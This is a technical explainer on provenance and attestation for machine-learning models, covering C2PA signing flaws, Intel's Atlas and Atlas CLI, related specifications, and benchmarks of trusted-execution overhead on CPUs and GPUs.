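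An in-toto layout suits work inside one organisation, so the invoice company could use one for cleaning, training and evaluation. It could use C2PA manifests for the files it receives from the supplier and those it publishes on the hub, because the ingredient graph suits files that pass between strangers. Customers would then have to trust that the company had enforced its layout, unless it also published the attestations.

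### A camera that signed an AI image

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which is based on C2PA and meant mainly for media organisations. According to Nikon's manual, owners import a certificate from Nikon Imaging Cloud, and the camera then records provenance in their photographs.

Photographer Adam Horshack found that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, could be used to sign a picture from another camera. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the camera's C2PA functionality the next day, in a notice quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully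 Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Later that month, Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. The email, which is also reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, said that credentials on existing photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Cameras that did not connect to Nikon's cloud kept their certificates and could still sign photographs.

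The revocation had little effect on people who checked the pictures. PetaPixel reported in September that validation tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, although Horshack's images failed once that check was switched on. Golaszewski and colleagues found the same weakness months later. Adobe's tool accepted the camera's signature on an AI image, another tool rejected it, and neither reported a revocation. They date the revocation to November 2025 and their test to more than six months later, which is impossible because their paper is dated 23 April 2026. Horshack's result suggests that Nikon had revoked at least some certificates by September.

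Golaszewski and colleagues explain that C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy and permits it only as an online query about the certificate. They write that version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns, and they advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism and legal evidence.

### If the data supplier's signer had the same flaw

Suppose the supplier's collection software signs every question and answer as a customer types it, and someone discovers that it also signs text pasted from a chatbot. Every signature is valid, and no key has been stolen. When the supplier revokes the certificate, all 50,000 items lose their trusted status, including the genuine ones, because nothing in the manifests distinguishes them from the pasted ones.

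Trusted time-stamps complicate the revocation. A time-stamp from an independent authority normally keeps a signature valid after its certificate expires or is revoked, provided the signer signed before then. This works when a key is stolen on a known date, but here the flaw existed from the start, so the revocation must take effect from the day the certificate was issued. Omitting time-stamps would make the manifests invalid once the certificate expired. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an unchanged signed file from an Arizona state pilot had validated in January 2025 but failed a year later.

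The invoice company is better placed than a newspaper reader because it chooses its own validator and can require revocation checks. Each certificate needs only one query, so checking takes little work if the supplier signs everything with a single key. The company also has to repeat the check, because its model's manifest may store the result of validating the dataset when training began, and that result will still be positive after the supplier revokes the certificate.

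Revocation does not undo the training, but the ingredient assertions identify which models used the dataset, as long as their producers listed it.

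## Atlas, which combines the standards with trusted hardware

A C2PA manifest lists only the ingredients its signer chooses to include. Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs, is meant to limit that choice by having software on the training machine compute the digests of input and output files. Trusted hardware protects this software from the machine's operator. Spoczynski and colleagues published the design and a prototype in 2025.

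### Parties and requirements

In the invoice example, the company and its data supplier are artifact producers, and the cloud operator is a machine-learning service provider. Atlas treats all three, along with the hub, as possible adversaries. It trusts the customers, the verifiers and the transparency service, which collects the records and runs the public log. An attack succeeds if it gets the transparency service to sign for a tampered file.

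This division may not hold in practice, because Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors, as well as independent parties, to run transparency services. If the invoice company ran its own, it would be both a suspect and a trusted party. The log's Merkle proofs would still expose a rewritten entry. But the service also keeps the golden values, the digests that verifiers expect to find, and Merkle proofs can't show that those were originally correct, so a regulator would want somebody else to run the service.

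The design has seven requirements:

| Requirement | How Atlas tries to meet it |
|---|---|
| R1: Verifiers can detect tampering with an artifact | Digests of every input and output |
| R2: Every transformation leaves an authenticated record | A signed record at the end of each step |
| R3: Verifiers can detect unauthorized operators, and steps that are missing or out of order | Records linked in a chain |
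| R4: Outsiders cannot interfere with a running pipeline | Pipeline code runs in a TEE |
| R5: Producers control who sees their data and models | The TEE, and optional encryption of the outputs |
| R6: Any pipeline can use Atlas | The same mechanisms at every stage |
| R7: Computing and storage costs stay low | Linked log trees, caching and checks in batches |

R3 is the hardest to meet. A chain shows which steps left records, but to notice a missing step, a verifier has to know which steps to expect. An in-toto layout lists the expected steps in a fixed format, and the pipeline's owner signs the layout. Atlas leaves the expected steps to each verifier's "expectations" and defines no format for them.

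### A chain of records

Atlas has four mechanisms, which work together in each step of the pipeline. For fine-tuning, they run as follows:

1. **Artifact measurement.** The attestation client, a program in the cloud operator's system, computes a digest of every file that the step takes in or puts out.
2. **Attested transformation.** The training code runs in a TEE. The client checks the environment before the start and records settings and changes to the weights during the run. At the end, it signs a record of all this with a key that the TEE generated.
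3. **Provenance chain.** The new record contains the digest of the earlier record for each input that passed verification.
4. **Transparency log.** The client sends the record to an append-only Merkle tree, which also holds the golden values. Each pipeline can have its own tree, and a later tree can include the root of an earlier one, so that verifiers have less to search.

The table shows the chain for the invoice model. A to F are the same digests as before, and h₁ to h₄ are the digests of the records themselves.

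| Record | Inputs | Output | Earlier record it contains | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | None | Raw data, E | None | h₁ |
| Cleaning | Raw data, E; cleaning script, F | Cleaned data, C | h₁ | h₂ |
| Training | Cleaned data, C; base weights, D; training script, B | Fine-tuned weights, A | h₂ | h₃ |
| Evaluation | Fine-tuned weights, A; test set | Evaluation report | h₃ | h₄ |

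A record's digest covers everything in the record, including the digest of the record before it:

h₃ = H(C, D, B, A, settings, hardware evidence, h₂).

If the supplier changed even one word of the delivery record, its digest would no longer be h₁, and the cleaning record's reference would no longer match it. The supplier couldn't repair this without new signatures on every later record.

This is stricter than in-toto's links, which connect steps only through file digests. Suppose the invoice company later signs a second cleaning record whose output also has digest C but whose input is a different supplier's data. Either record would fit an in-toto training step whose rules require only a file with digest C, but in Atlas only the record with digest h₂ fits.

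If the hub supplied a record for the base weights, the training record would also contain that record's digest, and the chain would branch. Most public models have no signed provenance, though, so D would probably be a bare digest, and the recorded history of the base weights would start at the download.

### How Atlas catches one altered answer

Suppose an attacker changes the bank account number in one of the 50,000 answers. When the training step takes in the cleaned data, the attestation client calls a verification service to check the file. The service fetches the golden values and the earlier records from the log and goes through three stages. The stage that catches the change depends on when the attacker made it.

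1. **Signature and digest.** If the attacker edits the cleaned file while it is in storage, the cleaning record is still genuine and gives digest C. The file now has a different digest, so the check fails at once.
2. **The step itself.** If the attacker plants a doctored cleaning script, the script writes the altered answer, and the client accurately records the new file's digest. The signature is valid, and the file matches its record. The service then compares the software that ran with the software it expected, and finds that the script's digest is not F.
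3. **The lineage.** If the attacker changes the raw data before cleaning, the data should already fail the first check when the cleaning step takes them in. If somebody runs the step anyway, the cleaning record won't contain h₁, because Atlas links only inputs that passed. At the training step, the service follows the chain backwards and finds the gap.

The verifier's policy determines how far back the third stage checks. A verifier who checks only the latest record to save time could accept the altered data.

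The second stage also depends on the expected values being trustworthy. If the company itself had written the doctored script and registered its digest as the expected value, everything would match.

### The prototype

Spoczynski and colleagues built their prototype for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes. The attestation client runs as a sidecar, a helper container alongside the pipeline's own containers, so the pipeline needs few changes. Kubeflow notifies the sidecar when a component starts or finishes, a file appears or a setting changes.

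The sidecar writes each record as a C2PA manifest. Existing software offered little support for generating these manifests automatically for models, so the team wrote a library of about 2,300 lines of Rust. A separate service obtains Intel TDX quotes and turns them into signed tokens, and the manifest includes a digest of the hardware evidence. The log extends Sigstore's Rekor and accepts a manifest only after checking its signature and measurements.

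Of the three standards, the prototype implements only C2PA. According to the paper, Atlas's data collection "would enable" SLSA provenance, in-toto could be used to write and check policies across the whole lifecycle, and OpenSSF Model Signing "might integrate" too. In the talk *Building Trust in ML*, Melara (2025), a co-author of the paper, presented Atlas as combining C2PA and SLSA, although SLSA support was planned and not part of the prototype.

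The prototype runs the verification service inside the sidecar because this was easier to implement. The verifier therefore runs on the cloud operator's machine, although the design treats the operator as untrusted and relies on trusted verifiers. A customer would have to repeat the checks elsewhere or use the hardware evidence to confirm that the sidecar was the expected one.

It is also unclear how the prototype would catch a producer who hides a data source. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the immutable record makes undeclared inputs detectable, but if the training script downloads extra data, Kubeflow may never list that data. The record would still identify the script, so someone who read the script could find the download. The paper's security analysis is based on the design and includes no trial attacks on the prototype.

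### What the 8% covers

Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas's training overhead stayed under 8% in every test, and that most of it was time spent generating manifests. They tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They ran the reranker on Intel Xeon processors, in versions based on two small language models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B.

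The 8% figure is preliminary. The paper has no table of running times and does not give the size of the datasets, the number of manifests per run, or the baseline. TDX itself slows a job down. The 8% includes that slowdown if the baseline was an ordinary VM, but excludes it if the baseline was a confidential VM without the sidecar. The second case fits better with manifests being the main source of overhead, but the first would also fit if the TDX slowdown was small.

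The percentage would also vary from job to job. As with AIBoMGen's bill of materials, the time for hashing and signing depends on the files, so the percentage falls as training gets longer. Saving checkpoints often would raise it.

Overhead also depends on how often the client requests hardware evidence. Spoczynski and colleagues warn that continuous hardware attestation of every component "introduces significant overhead". They suggest full checks at critical stages and lighter ones in between, but they don't report which schedule produced the 8% figure.

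To speed up verification, the service records which files have passed, rechecks only what has changed, and runs independent checks in parallel. This reduced verification time by up to 50% compared with the team's own unoptimized version. The paper gives no figure in seconds, so readers cannot tell whether the saving matters, and it applies only when much of the pipeline stays the same between runs. Cached results can also go out of date. The paper describes how the service clears them after a change or a failed check, but not what happens when a supplier revokes a certificate, as in the Nikon case.

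The largest gap is that the prototype's TDX protection covers the processor and main memory but not the GPU, where most language models are trained. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, Atlas secures the transfer of data between the two, but attesting the GPU requires confidential GPU computing, which the later system PAL*M uses for fine-tuning. Without it, an operator who tampered with the calculations on the GPU could still receive a valid record. The paper also leaves training on several machines at once for future work, so Atlas cannot yet produce a record for a large model's training run.

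### Atlas CLI

Intel Labs turned parts of the design into an open-source command-line tool, Atlas CLI. It released the first version on 6 June 2025 and version 0.2.0 on 16 October (Intel Labs, *Atlas CLI*, 2025). According to the introduction to version 0.3.0, the code is still unstable and not intended for production.

The prototype's sidecar monitors a pipeline as it runs, whereas someone has to call Atlas CLI and specify which files to record. *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, describes a workflow that begins once a process such as fine-tuning is complete. An engineer who skipped the cleaning script could therefore give the tool the wrong list of files.

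The tool does support more standards than the prototype:

| Standard or component | Prototype in the paper | Atlas CLI 0.3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA | Manifests for artifacts and steps | Manifests for datasets, models, software and evaluations |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Possible addition | Optional format for model manifests |
| SLSA | Possible addition | Generates build provenance, with gaps |
| in-toto | Candidate for policies | Signed statements, but no layouts |
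| Transparency log | Extended Rekor | Rekor or Atlas's own log, but not for SLSA provenance |
| Intel TDX | Evidence for each environment | Optional for C2PA manifests; not yet used for SLSA provenance |

Version 0.2.0 included model signing, which was only planned when Intel announced version 0.1.0. In this format, the tool makes a C2PA manifest the predicate of an in-toto statement and signs the statement in a DSSE envelope.

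The *in-toto Attestation Generation Library*, which produces these statements, has functions for describing files and for creating and signing statements. It has none for reading a layout or checking a series of steps against one, and *atlas-cli 0.3.0* lists no such command. The tool can verify the link between two manifests, but it does not implement the paper's idea of using in-toto for policies.

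#### SLSA provenance from a command line

Version 0.3.0 has a command that generates SLSA provenance for a pipeline. The user lists the inputs, the pipeline script and the products, and the tool hashes the files and signs the result. Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI SLSA Build Provenance Generator*, the source code for this command, shows what ends up in the record:

- The builder is always Atlas CLI, identified by its address on GitHub, whoever runs the tool and wherever.
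- The finishing time is the moment when the user generates the record, which may be long after training.
- The digests of the inputs are among the external parameters. The list of resolved dependencies is empty.
- The option for TDX evidence has no effect. A comment in the code marks it as work to do.
- If the user asks the function to store the provenance instead of printing it, it reports success and stores nothing.

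Placing the digests among the external parameters helps because, under SLSA, verifiers should check those parameters, whereas builders may leave entries out of the dependency list. A customer who followed SLSA's rules would therefore have to compare the dataset's digest with an expected value.

The builder field is a bigger problem. It contains the same GitHub address for every user, so a verifier who trusted that address without also checking the signing key would be trusting every user of Atlas CLI. From L2 upwards, SLSA requires a hosted service to generate and sign the provenance itself. Atlas CLI signs with whatever key the user supplies, so its provenance reaches only L1 unless a training service runs the tool with its own key and denies its customers access to that key.

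#### Links, quotes and log entries

The source code also differs from the paper's design in how it protects the chain. In the paper, each record contains the digest of the one before, and the signature covers both. *atlas-cli 0.2.0* does this for the model-signing format, but in its standalone C2PA format it signs the manifest before adding the links, so the signature cannot cover them. Anyone able to edit the stored manifest could replace h₁ with the digest of another supplier's record, and the signature would still verify. If the tool can't find the earlier manifest, it prints a warning and continues without the link.

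Storing a manifest in Rekor helps, because version 0.3.0 of the tool then puts the manifest in a signed envelope. Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI User Guide* explains that Rekor receives only the manifest's digest, the signature and the certificate, and that users must keep the manifest themselves. This suits a company that wants to keep its suppliers confidential. But an auditor can't read a model's history from the log, and if a company loses or discards an embarrassing manifest, the log entry proves only that the manifest existed.

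In the paper, the TEE generates the signing key so that the quote can attest to the signature. Atlas CLI instead uses a key file, which users must create and protect, according to the user guide. In version 0.2.0, the function that fetches the hardware evidence receives neither the manifest's digest nor the signing key. The evidence therefore seems to show that a genuine TDX machine was running, but not that this machine produced this manifest, and a dishonest user could copy the evidence from one manifest to another. C2PA's partial claim prevents such copying. According to the announcement of Atlas CLI version 0.1.0, however, signatures "can be traced back to the specific CVM" (confidential VM).

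Hardware support is narrow in any case. The user guide limits it to Ubuntu on certain Google Cloud machines with TDX 1.5 or later.

The tool can also record an evaluation, but the user types in the scores. The manifest contains the digest of the results file, which makes later changes to the file detectable. Readers still have to find out for themselves whether anyone ran the test on weights A.

### Dell's pipeline

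Sun and Evans (2026), who work at Dell, presented a pipeline in October 2026 that joins similar parts without a new framework. It has four parts:

- MLflow and OpenLineage report events, for example that a training job read a certain dataset, and a program called Marquez keeps track of the resulting lineage.
- RATS, an architecture for remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers the state of the machines.
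- SLSA provenance and a Sigstore signature cover the finished model.
- Adapters put the lineage events into signed RATS tokens, which ties the history to the machine that reported it.

Spoczynski and colleagues criticise experiment trackers because their records are usually unauthenticated, so anyone with access to the database can rewrite them. Dell's adapters address this weakness by signing what the trackers report, and engineers can keep the trackers they already use. This should be easier to adopt than Atlas, but an adapter can sign only what the tracker reports, so if a job reads a file without reporting it, there is no event to sign.

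According to Sun and Evans, the system runs in an operational pipeline, blocks steps that lack valid attestation, and detects stages that are unverified or in the wrong order. That would make it the most practical of the combinations so far, but the evidence is thin. Their abstract omits the overhead, the name of the hardware, and the number of faulty runs they tried. They also write there that SLSA, in-toto and bills of materials do not cover AI models at all, overlooking AIBoMGen and Google's work on SLSA for models.

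### A chain that continues to the model's answers

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain from the training data to each answer the model gives. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It is dated 31 March 2026 and expires on 2 October. Sharif reports no implementation or measurements.

The chain has up to five kinds of record, each with the digest of the one before:

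1. **Training data:** the root of a Merkle tree over all documents, with statements about licences and screening for poisoned data.
2. **Weights:** their digest and the model's architecture.
3. **Quantization (optional):** the link between the full model and a compressed copy with less precise numbers, including the rounding error in each layer.
4. **Deployment:** the weights' digest, a hardware quote, and the public key that will sign answers.
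5. **Answer:** digests of the question and the answer, signed with that key.

The Merkle tree lets a company prove that a given document was in its training data without revealing the other documents. The third record, unusually, includes error figures. A layer whose error is far above normal may have been tampered with, so Sharif recommends rejecting models above a set limit. This check would not catch an attack that stayed within the normal rounding error.

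The link between data and weights is the weakest. The hardware quote appears only in the deployment record, so it can help show which model is producing the responses but not what that model was trained on. Customers have only the company's signed statement about the training data, although the draft lists falsified data provenance as a threat. Atlas at least runs the training step inside a TEE.

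The format is also poorly suited to fine-tuning. The record for the weights has a field for one training-data record and none for a base model, so the invoice model's record could not reference the weights it started from. The draft also defines its own formats instead of using in-toto statements or C2PA manifests, so verifiers would have to support another kind of record. Tan and colleagues' promotion gate is also only a proposal, but it uses existing formats, with training claims in in-toto attestations and release claims in a CycloneDX bill of materials.

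### Records for the running model

Two further specifications begin where Atlas's training record ends. Both come from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI.

TRACE defines a signed record of what an AI agent did and where it ran. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and handed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes an example record with the digest of the model's weights, a measurement of the machine's software, the agent's policy and a digest of its calls to other programs. One field refers to SLSA build provenance, so a TRACE record could point back to the training run, although it doesn't describe the training.

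The current release is a developer preview with a reference implementation for Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The Linux Foundation (2026) counts nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but these include automated downloads and don't show that anyone relies on the records.

The Weight Custody Manifest is for companies that want to let customers run a model without giving them readable weights. The invoice company could send a customer encrypted weights and a policy listing the approved serving software. A key service checks the hardware quote from the customer's machine against the policy, then encrypts the decryption key so that only that machine can read it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes an optional link to an OpenSSF Model Signing signature, which would tie the policy to the weights the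 producer signed.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration proves much less, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. It runs as one ordinary Python program with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the public suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic against artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. When Siddique ran the program, it released the key for the approved software and refused it after the measurement changed.

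Siddique notes that an approved serving program with a function for exporting weights can still export them once it has the key. The invoice company would therefore have to review the customer's software before adding it to the policy.

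## What trusted execution costs on CPUs and GPUs

Atlas's figure of under 8% overhead does not isolate the effect of the TEE. Other researchers have timed TEEs alone, and their results range from no measurable slowdown to a simulated training job that took 80 times as long. The slowdown depends mostly on how much data a job moves between protected chips and whether its software can keep computing during the transfers.

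### Where the time goes

On a CPU, memory encryption adds little time to a job that does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches, and more to one that spends most of its time fetching data. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) timed each part of a language model running inside a confidential VM. Most of the added time was in the parts that move the most data, which suggests that memory encryption is a major cause.

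Virtualization itself also adds overhead, because the processor must translate each memory address twice, once for the VM and once for the real machine. Operating systems reduce this work by dividing memory into large pages. Chrapek and colleagues found that Intel TDX used 2 MB pages even when they had reserved 1 GB pages, and that smaller pages reduced a VM's performance by 3% to 5%.

Some tasks, such as reading a disk, require the hypervisor. The processor must then exit the confidential VM, hiding the VM's state from the host and restoring it afterwards. Since the hypervisor cannot read the VM's encrypted memory, data pass through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, as *CVM-Store* (2026) describes for storage. A language model needs few such exits once it is loaded.

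A GPU adds more traffic. Its driver has its own bounce buffers, and a transfer from CPU to GPU works as follows:

1. The CPU encrypts the data and puts them in a bounce buffer in ordinary memory.
2. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices.
3. The GPU checks that nobody has altered the data and decrypts them into its own memory.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU on NVIDIA's B200 with Intel TDX. Large transfers reached about 10 GB per second. Only one processor core at a time encrypts for each GPU, so extra threads didn't help, and using 16 cut the speed to 5.4 GB per second. In another test, the speed was 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those rates, loading a 100 GB model would take 29 seconds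 instead of two.

The CPU also encrypts the command it sends each time it launches a small program on the GPU, which raised the time per launch from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. A model can need hundreds of launches to produce one token, the unit of text it processes.

GPUs that work together usually exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. The H100 can't encrypt NVLink traffic, so H100s in confidential mode have to communicate securely through the host, according to Chrapek and colleagues. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption reduced the speed of copies between GPUs by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

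### Estimating the overhead of a job

For a job that repeats the same step many times, a rough estimate is

overhead ≈ added transfer time per step / computing time per step.

The added transfer time is

V × (1/s₁ − 1/s₀) + n × d,

where V is the amount of data moved, s₀ and s₁ are the transfer speeds without and with the TEE, n is the number of launches, and d is the added delay per launch.

Suppose the invoice company fine-tunes its model on one B200, and each step takes 0.5 seconds of computing and 2,000 launches. A batch of 32 examples, with 512 tokens each and 8 bytes per token, is 131 KB. Copying it takes about 20 microseconds, or 0.004% of the step. The launches add 2,000 × 12 microseconds, or 24 milliseconds, a 4.8% overhead. The real figure would probably be lower, because the CPU can send many launches in advance while the GPU is still busy.

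*Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) cites a vendor's figure of about 45% overhead from trusted execution when training ResNet-50, an image classifier, on H100s. The size of the training data helps explain this figure, because images are much larger than text. A batch of 1,024 images of 224 by 224 pixels, in 32-bit numbers, takes up 617 MB.

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four GPUs, each with a full copy of the model and a different share of the examples. At every step, the GPUs must add up their gradients, the corrections each has computed for the weights. At 4 bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 6 GB. In the usual method, ring all-reduce, the GPUs pass pieces of the gradients around a circle, and each of *n* GPUs sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the gradients. With four GPUs, each sends 9 GB per step.

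| Connection | Speed without TEE | Speed with TEE | Added time | Overhead on a 0.5-second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four VMs with one H100 each, over a network | 40 GB/s | 3 GB/s | 2.8 s | 555% |
| Four B200s in one server, over encrypted NVLink | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 0.009 s | 2% |

Chrapek and colleagues cite the H100 speeds in their 2025 paper, and Asad and Grunseid measured the B200 speeds. The same training job could therefore be impractical on one confidential system and almost unaffected on another.

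A test by Asad and Grunseid fits the estimate well. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with vLLM, a program for serving language models. They put the number of launches at about 185 per step, which predicts 2.2 milliseconds of added time. Step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28 milliseconds, or 51%.

The estimate is less reliable for jobs that normally transfer data and compute at the same time. If a TEE forces the GPU to wait for a transfer, the whole wait delays the job, including the part that used to overlap with computation.

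### Llama 2 on Intel processors

In *Fortify Your Foundations*, Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on an Intel Xeon Gold 6530. They compared bare hardware, an ordinary VM, a TDX confidential VM, and a single program protected by SGX.

| Set-up | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGX | Bare hardware | 4.6–6.6% |
| Ordinary VM | Bare hardware | 1.9–5.1% |
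| TDX | Bare hardware | 5.8–11.1% |
| TDX | Ordinary VM | 3.1–7.5% |

The ranges combine lost speed with added delay per token. The abstract's figure of less than 10% overhead compared with bare hardware is true of SGX but not of every TDX test. The last row is the relevant one for a company that already rents VMs. The model read nothing from disk or network while generating text, so these tests give little indication of the overhead for a job that constantly reads files.

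The 2025 study added the 70-billion-parameter version, which did not fit in the memory attached to one processor. With two processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%, partly because the processors encrypt the data they exchange and partly because neither TEE properly supports placing data in the memory nearest the processor that will use them. Sub-NUMA clustering, a memory setting that usually speeds up machine learning, raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, so Chrapek and colleagues turned it off.

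The 2024 paper had four co-authors from Intel Labs, including Marcin Spoczynski, who also worked on Atlas. Intel provided hardware and funding for the 2025 paper. However, Chrapek and colleagues published their configurations, so others can repeat the tests.

### Inference on one GPU

Early results for GPUs were encouraging. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, tested three models on an H100 and an H200 with confidential mode on and off. On the H100, with one request at a time, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced 123 tokens per second with the mode on and 132 with it off, an overhead of 7.4%. The 70-billion-parameter version showed no measurable slowdown.

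Zhu and colleagues conclude that the overhead shrinks as models grow. But their large model produced only one token every 400 milliseconds (2.5 per second) even without the TEE, so a few milliseconds of added time are hard to distinguish from normal variation. Faster software running the same model would have a higher percentage overhead. The lead authors also work for Phala, which sells confidential computing.

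Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured a throughput loss of 4.4% to 7.5% for the smallest Llama 2 model on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The loss was lower for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200. It also claims to add no overhead, but its baseline is a confidential VM, so the comparison leaves out the TEE's own overhead.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a less favourable result from Anonym, a part of Mozilla, which does not make the hardware. The team rented a machine with one H100 from Google Cloud, kept a fixed number of requests running at all times, and found an overhead of 11.5% to 20.2%. In confidential mode, the larger of their two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, peaked at 0.84 requests per second with 32 running at once, compared with 1.01 with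 40 on the ordinary machine.

Wang and colleagues also report that the first token took 22% to 28% longer to arrive with the TEE when requests came in at a fixed rate. This is weaker evidence of the TEE's overhead. They sent the smaller model, Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second, but the machine without the TEE completed only 1.54 per second in the other test. If the requests were of similar length, both machines were badly overloaded, and most of the average wait for a first token (280 seconds without the TEE, 341 with it) would have been spent in a queue.

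They did not measure which component caused the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid's tests suggest that the serving software can make a large difference. Fast serving software prepares the next step while the last token is still being copied from the GPU to the CPU. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy, so the GPU sits idle between steps. With Qwen3-8B on one B200, this cut throughput by 34% to 39%, which is an overhead of 52% to 64%. A different model, whose design prevents this preparation even outside confidential mode, lost only 2% to 3%.

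Moving the copy to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, close to the time without protection. In a broader test of the corrected software, the performance loss was mostly under 1%, though it reached 6.5% for long inputs and outputs. That test used a model with 72 billion parameters, whose longer steps would have hidden part of the overhead anyway. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, but they publish the unfavourable results along with the good ones. They say the correction is not yet standard in the main serving programs, so a company that installs one today may get the slow version.

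They also warn that a confidential GPU can stay in a bad state after earlier jobs. In one of their early tests, a workload lost 16%, but only 2% after a restart.

### Inference on several GPUs

Once the software no longer wastes time on launches and copies, encrypted traffic between GPUs is the main remaining source of overhead. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s. For inputs of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, throughput fell by about 3%. With answers of only 256 tokens, it fell by 14%, which is an overhead of 17%. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the input, and a long answer spreads this overhead over more tokens. The invoice company's model would probably have an overhead near the higher figure, since most questions about invoices have short answers.

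Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the performance loss from trusted execution to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed. The GPUs used tensor parallelism, which splits the work on every layer among them and requires them to combine their results after each one. Giving each GPU different requests, or different parts of the model, requires less traffic between GPUs. In a separate comparison, as inputs grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% for a model with tensor parallelism and fell from 11% to 2% for another model without it.

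NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. Its table for the newer B300 shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%, and only two of the 14 settings reach 98%. NVIDIA's tests also used software with the improved copying. The table is consistent with Asad and Grunseid's results, but customers should plan for the average loss or worse. For rented H100s, Wang and colleagues' range of 11.5% to 20.2% is a more cautious guide.

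### Training on several GPUs

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the highest overheads, in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They trained six models with the method from the gradient example, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model. On four GPUs, a training step took on average 8.68 times as long with trusted execution as without it. For GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, a step took 41.6 times as long on four GPUs and 81.8 times as long on eight.

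PyTorch, the training software, normally sends gradients in many small batches so that GPUs can start exchanging them before they finish computing. Without a TEE, this exchange took at most 2.6% of GPT-2 XL's training time. With a TEE, each GPU must also encrypt and tag the data it sends, and decrypt the data it receives and check the tag for tampering. Lee and colleagues count 4 × *k* × (*n* − 1) such operations per step for *k* exchanges among *n* GPUs. GPT-2 XL needs 142 exchanges per step, so four GPUs perform 1,704 operations.

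Sending fewer, larger batches helps. When Lee and colleagues raised the batch size setting to 400 MB, the number of transfers fell from 145 to nine, while each took only 60% longer. Training GPT-2 XL on two GPUs then took 1.62 times as long as without a TEE, and on four GPUs it took 3.03 times as long. The four-GPU figure doesn't quite fit their report that the change made training on four GPUs 7.31 times faster, which would reduce the earlier 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold.

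These figures are estimates of a TEE's overhead, not timings of a complete TEE. NVIDIA had not released drivers for this kind of training inside a confidential VM, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. They checked the programs against a real confidential H100, but only with a single GPU, so the check did not cover traffic between GPUs. GPT-2 XL also trained on one example at a time per GPU, so there was little computation to offset the time spent exchanging 6 GB of gradients.

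Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic itself, and the measured overhead is far lower. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers on eight B200s, and a step took 15.8 seconds with the TEE and 13.95 without it, an overhead of 13%. The overhead was 11% for a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token. Their summary gives a range of 10% to 13%, but their table also includes an 8-bit run with an overhead of 24%. That run was slower than the 16-bit one even without the TEE, so it may have been poorly tuned.

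The two studies split the work differently, so the difference between their results is not a direct measure of the new hardware. Still, that difference makes Lee and colleagues' highest figures a poor guide to training on Blackwell, though they remain a useful warning for systems that encrypt gradients in software.

NVIDIA also offers Protected PCIe on H100 and H200 systems. It encrypts the connection to the CPU but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, which makes it fast. According to Lee and colleagues, its security therefore depends on nobody being able to tap the links between GPUs. This protection is weaker for a company that doesn't trust its cloud operator, whose staff can open the server.

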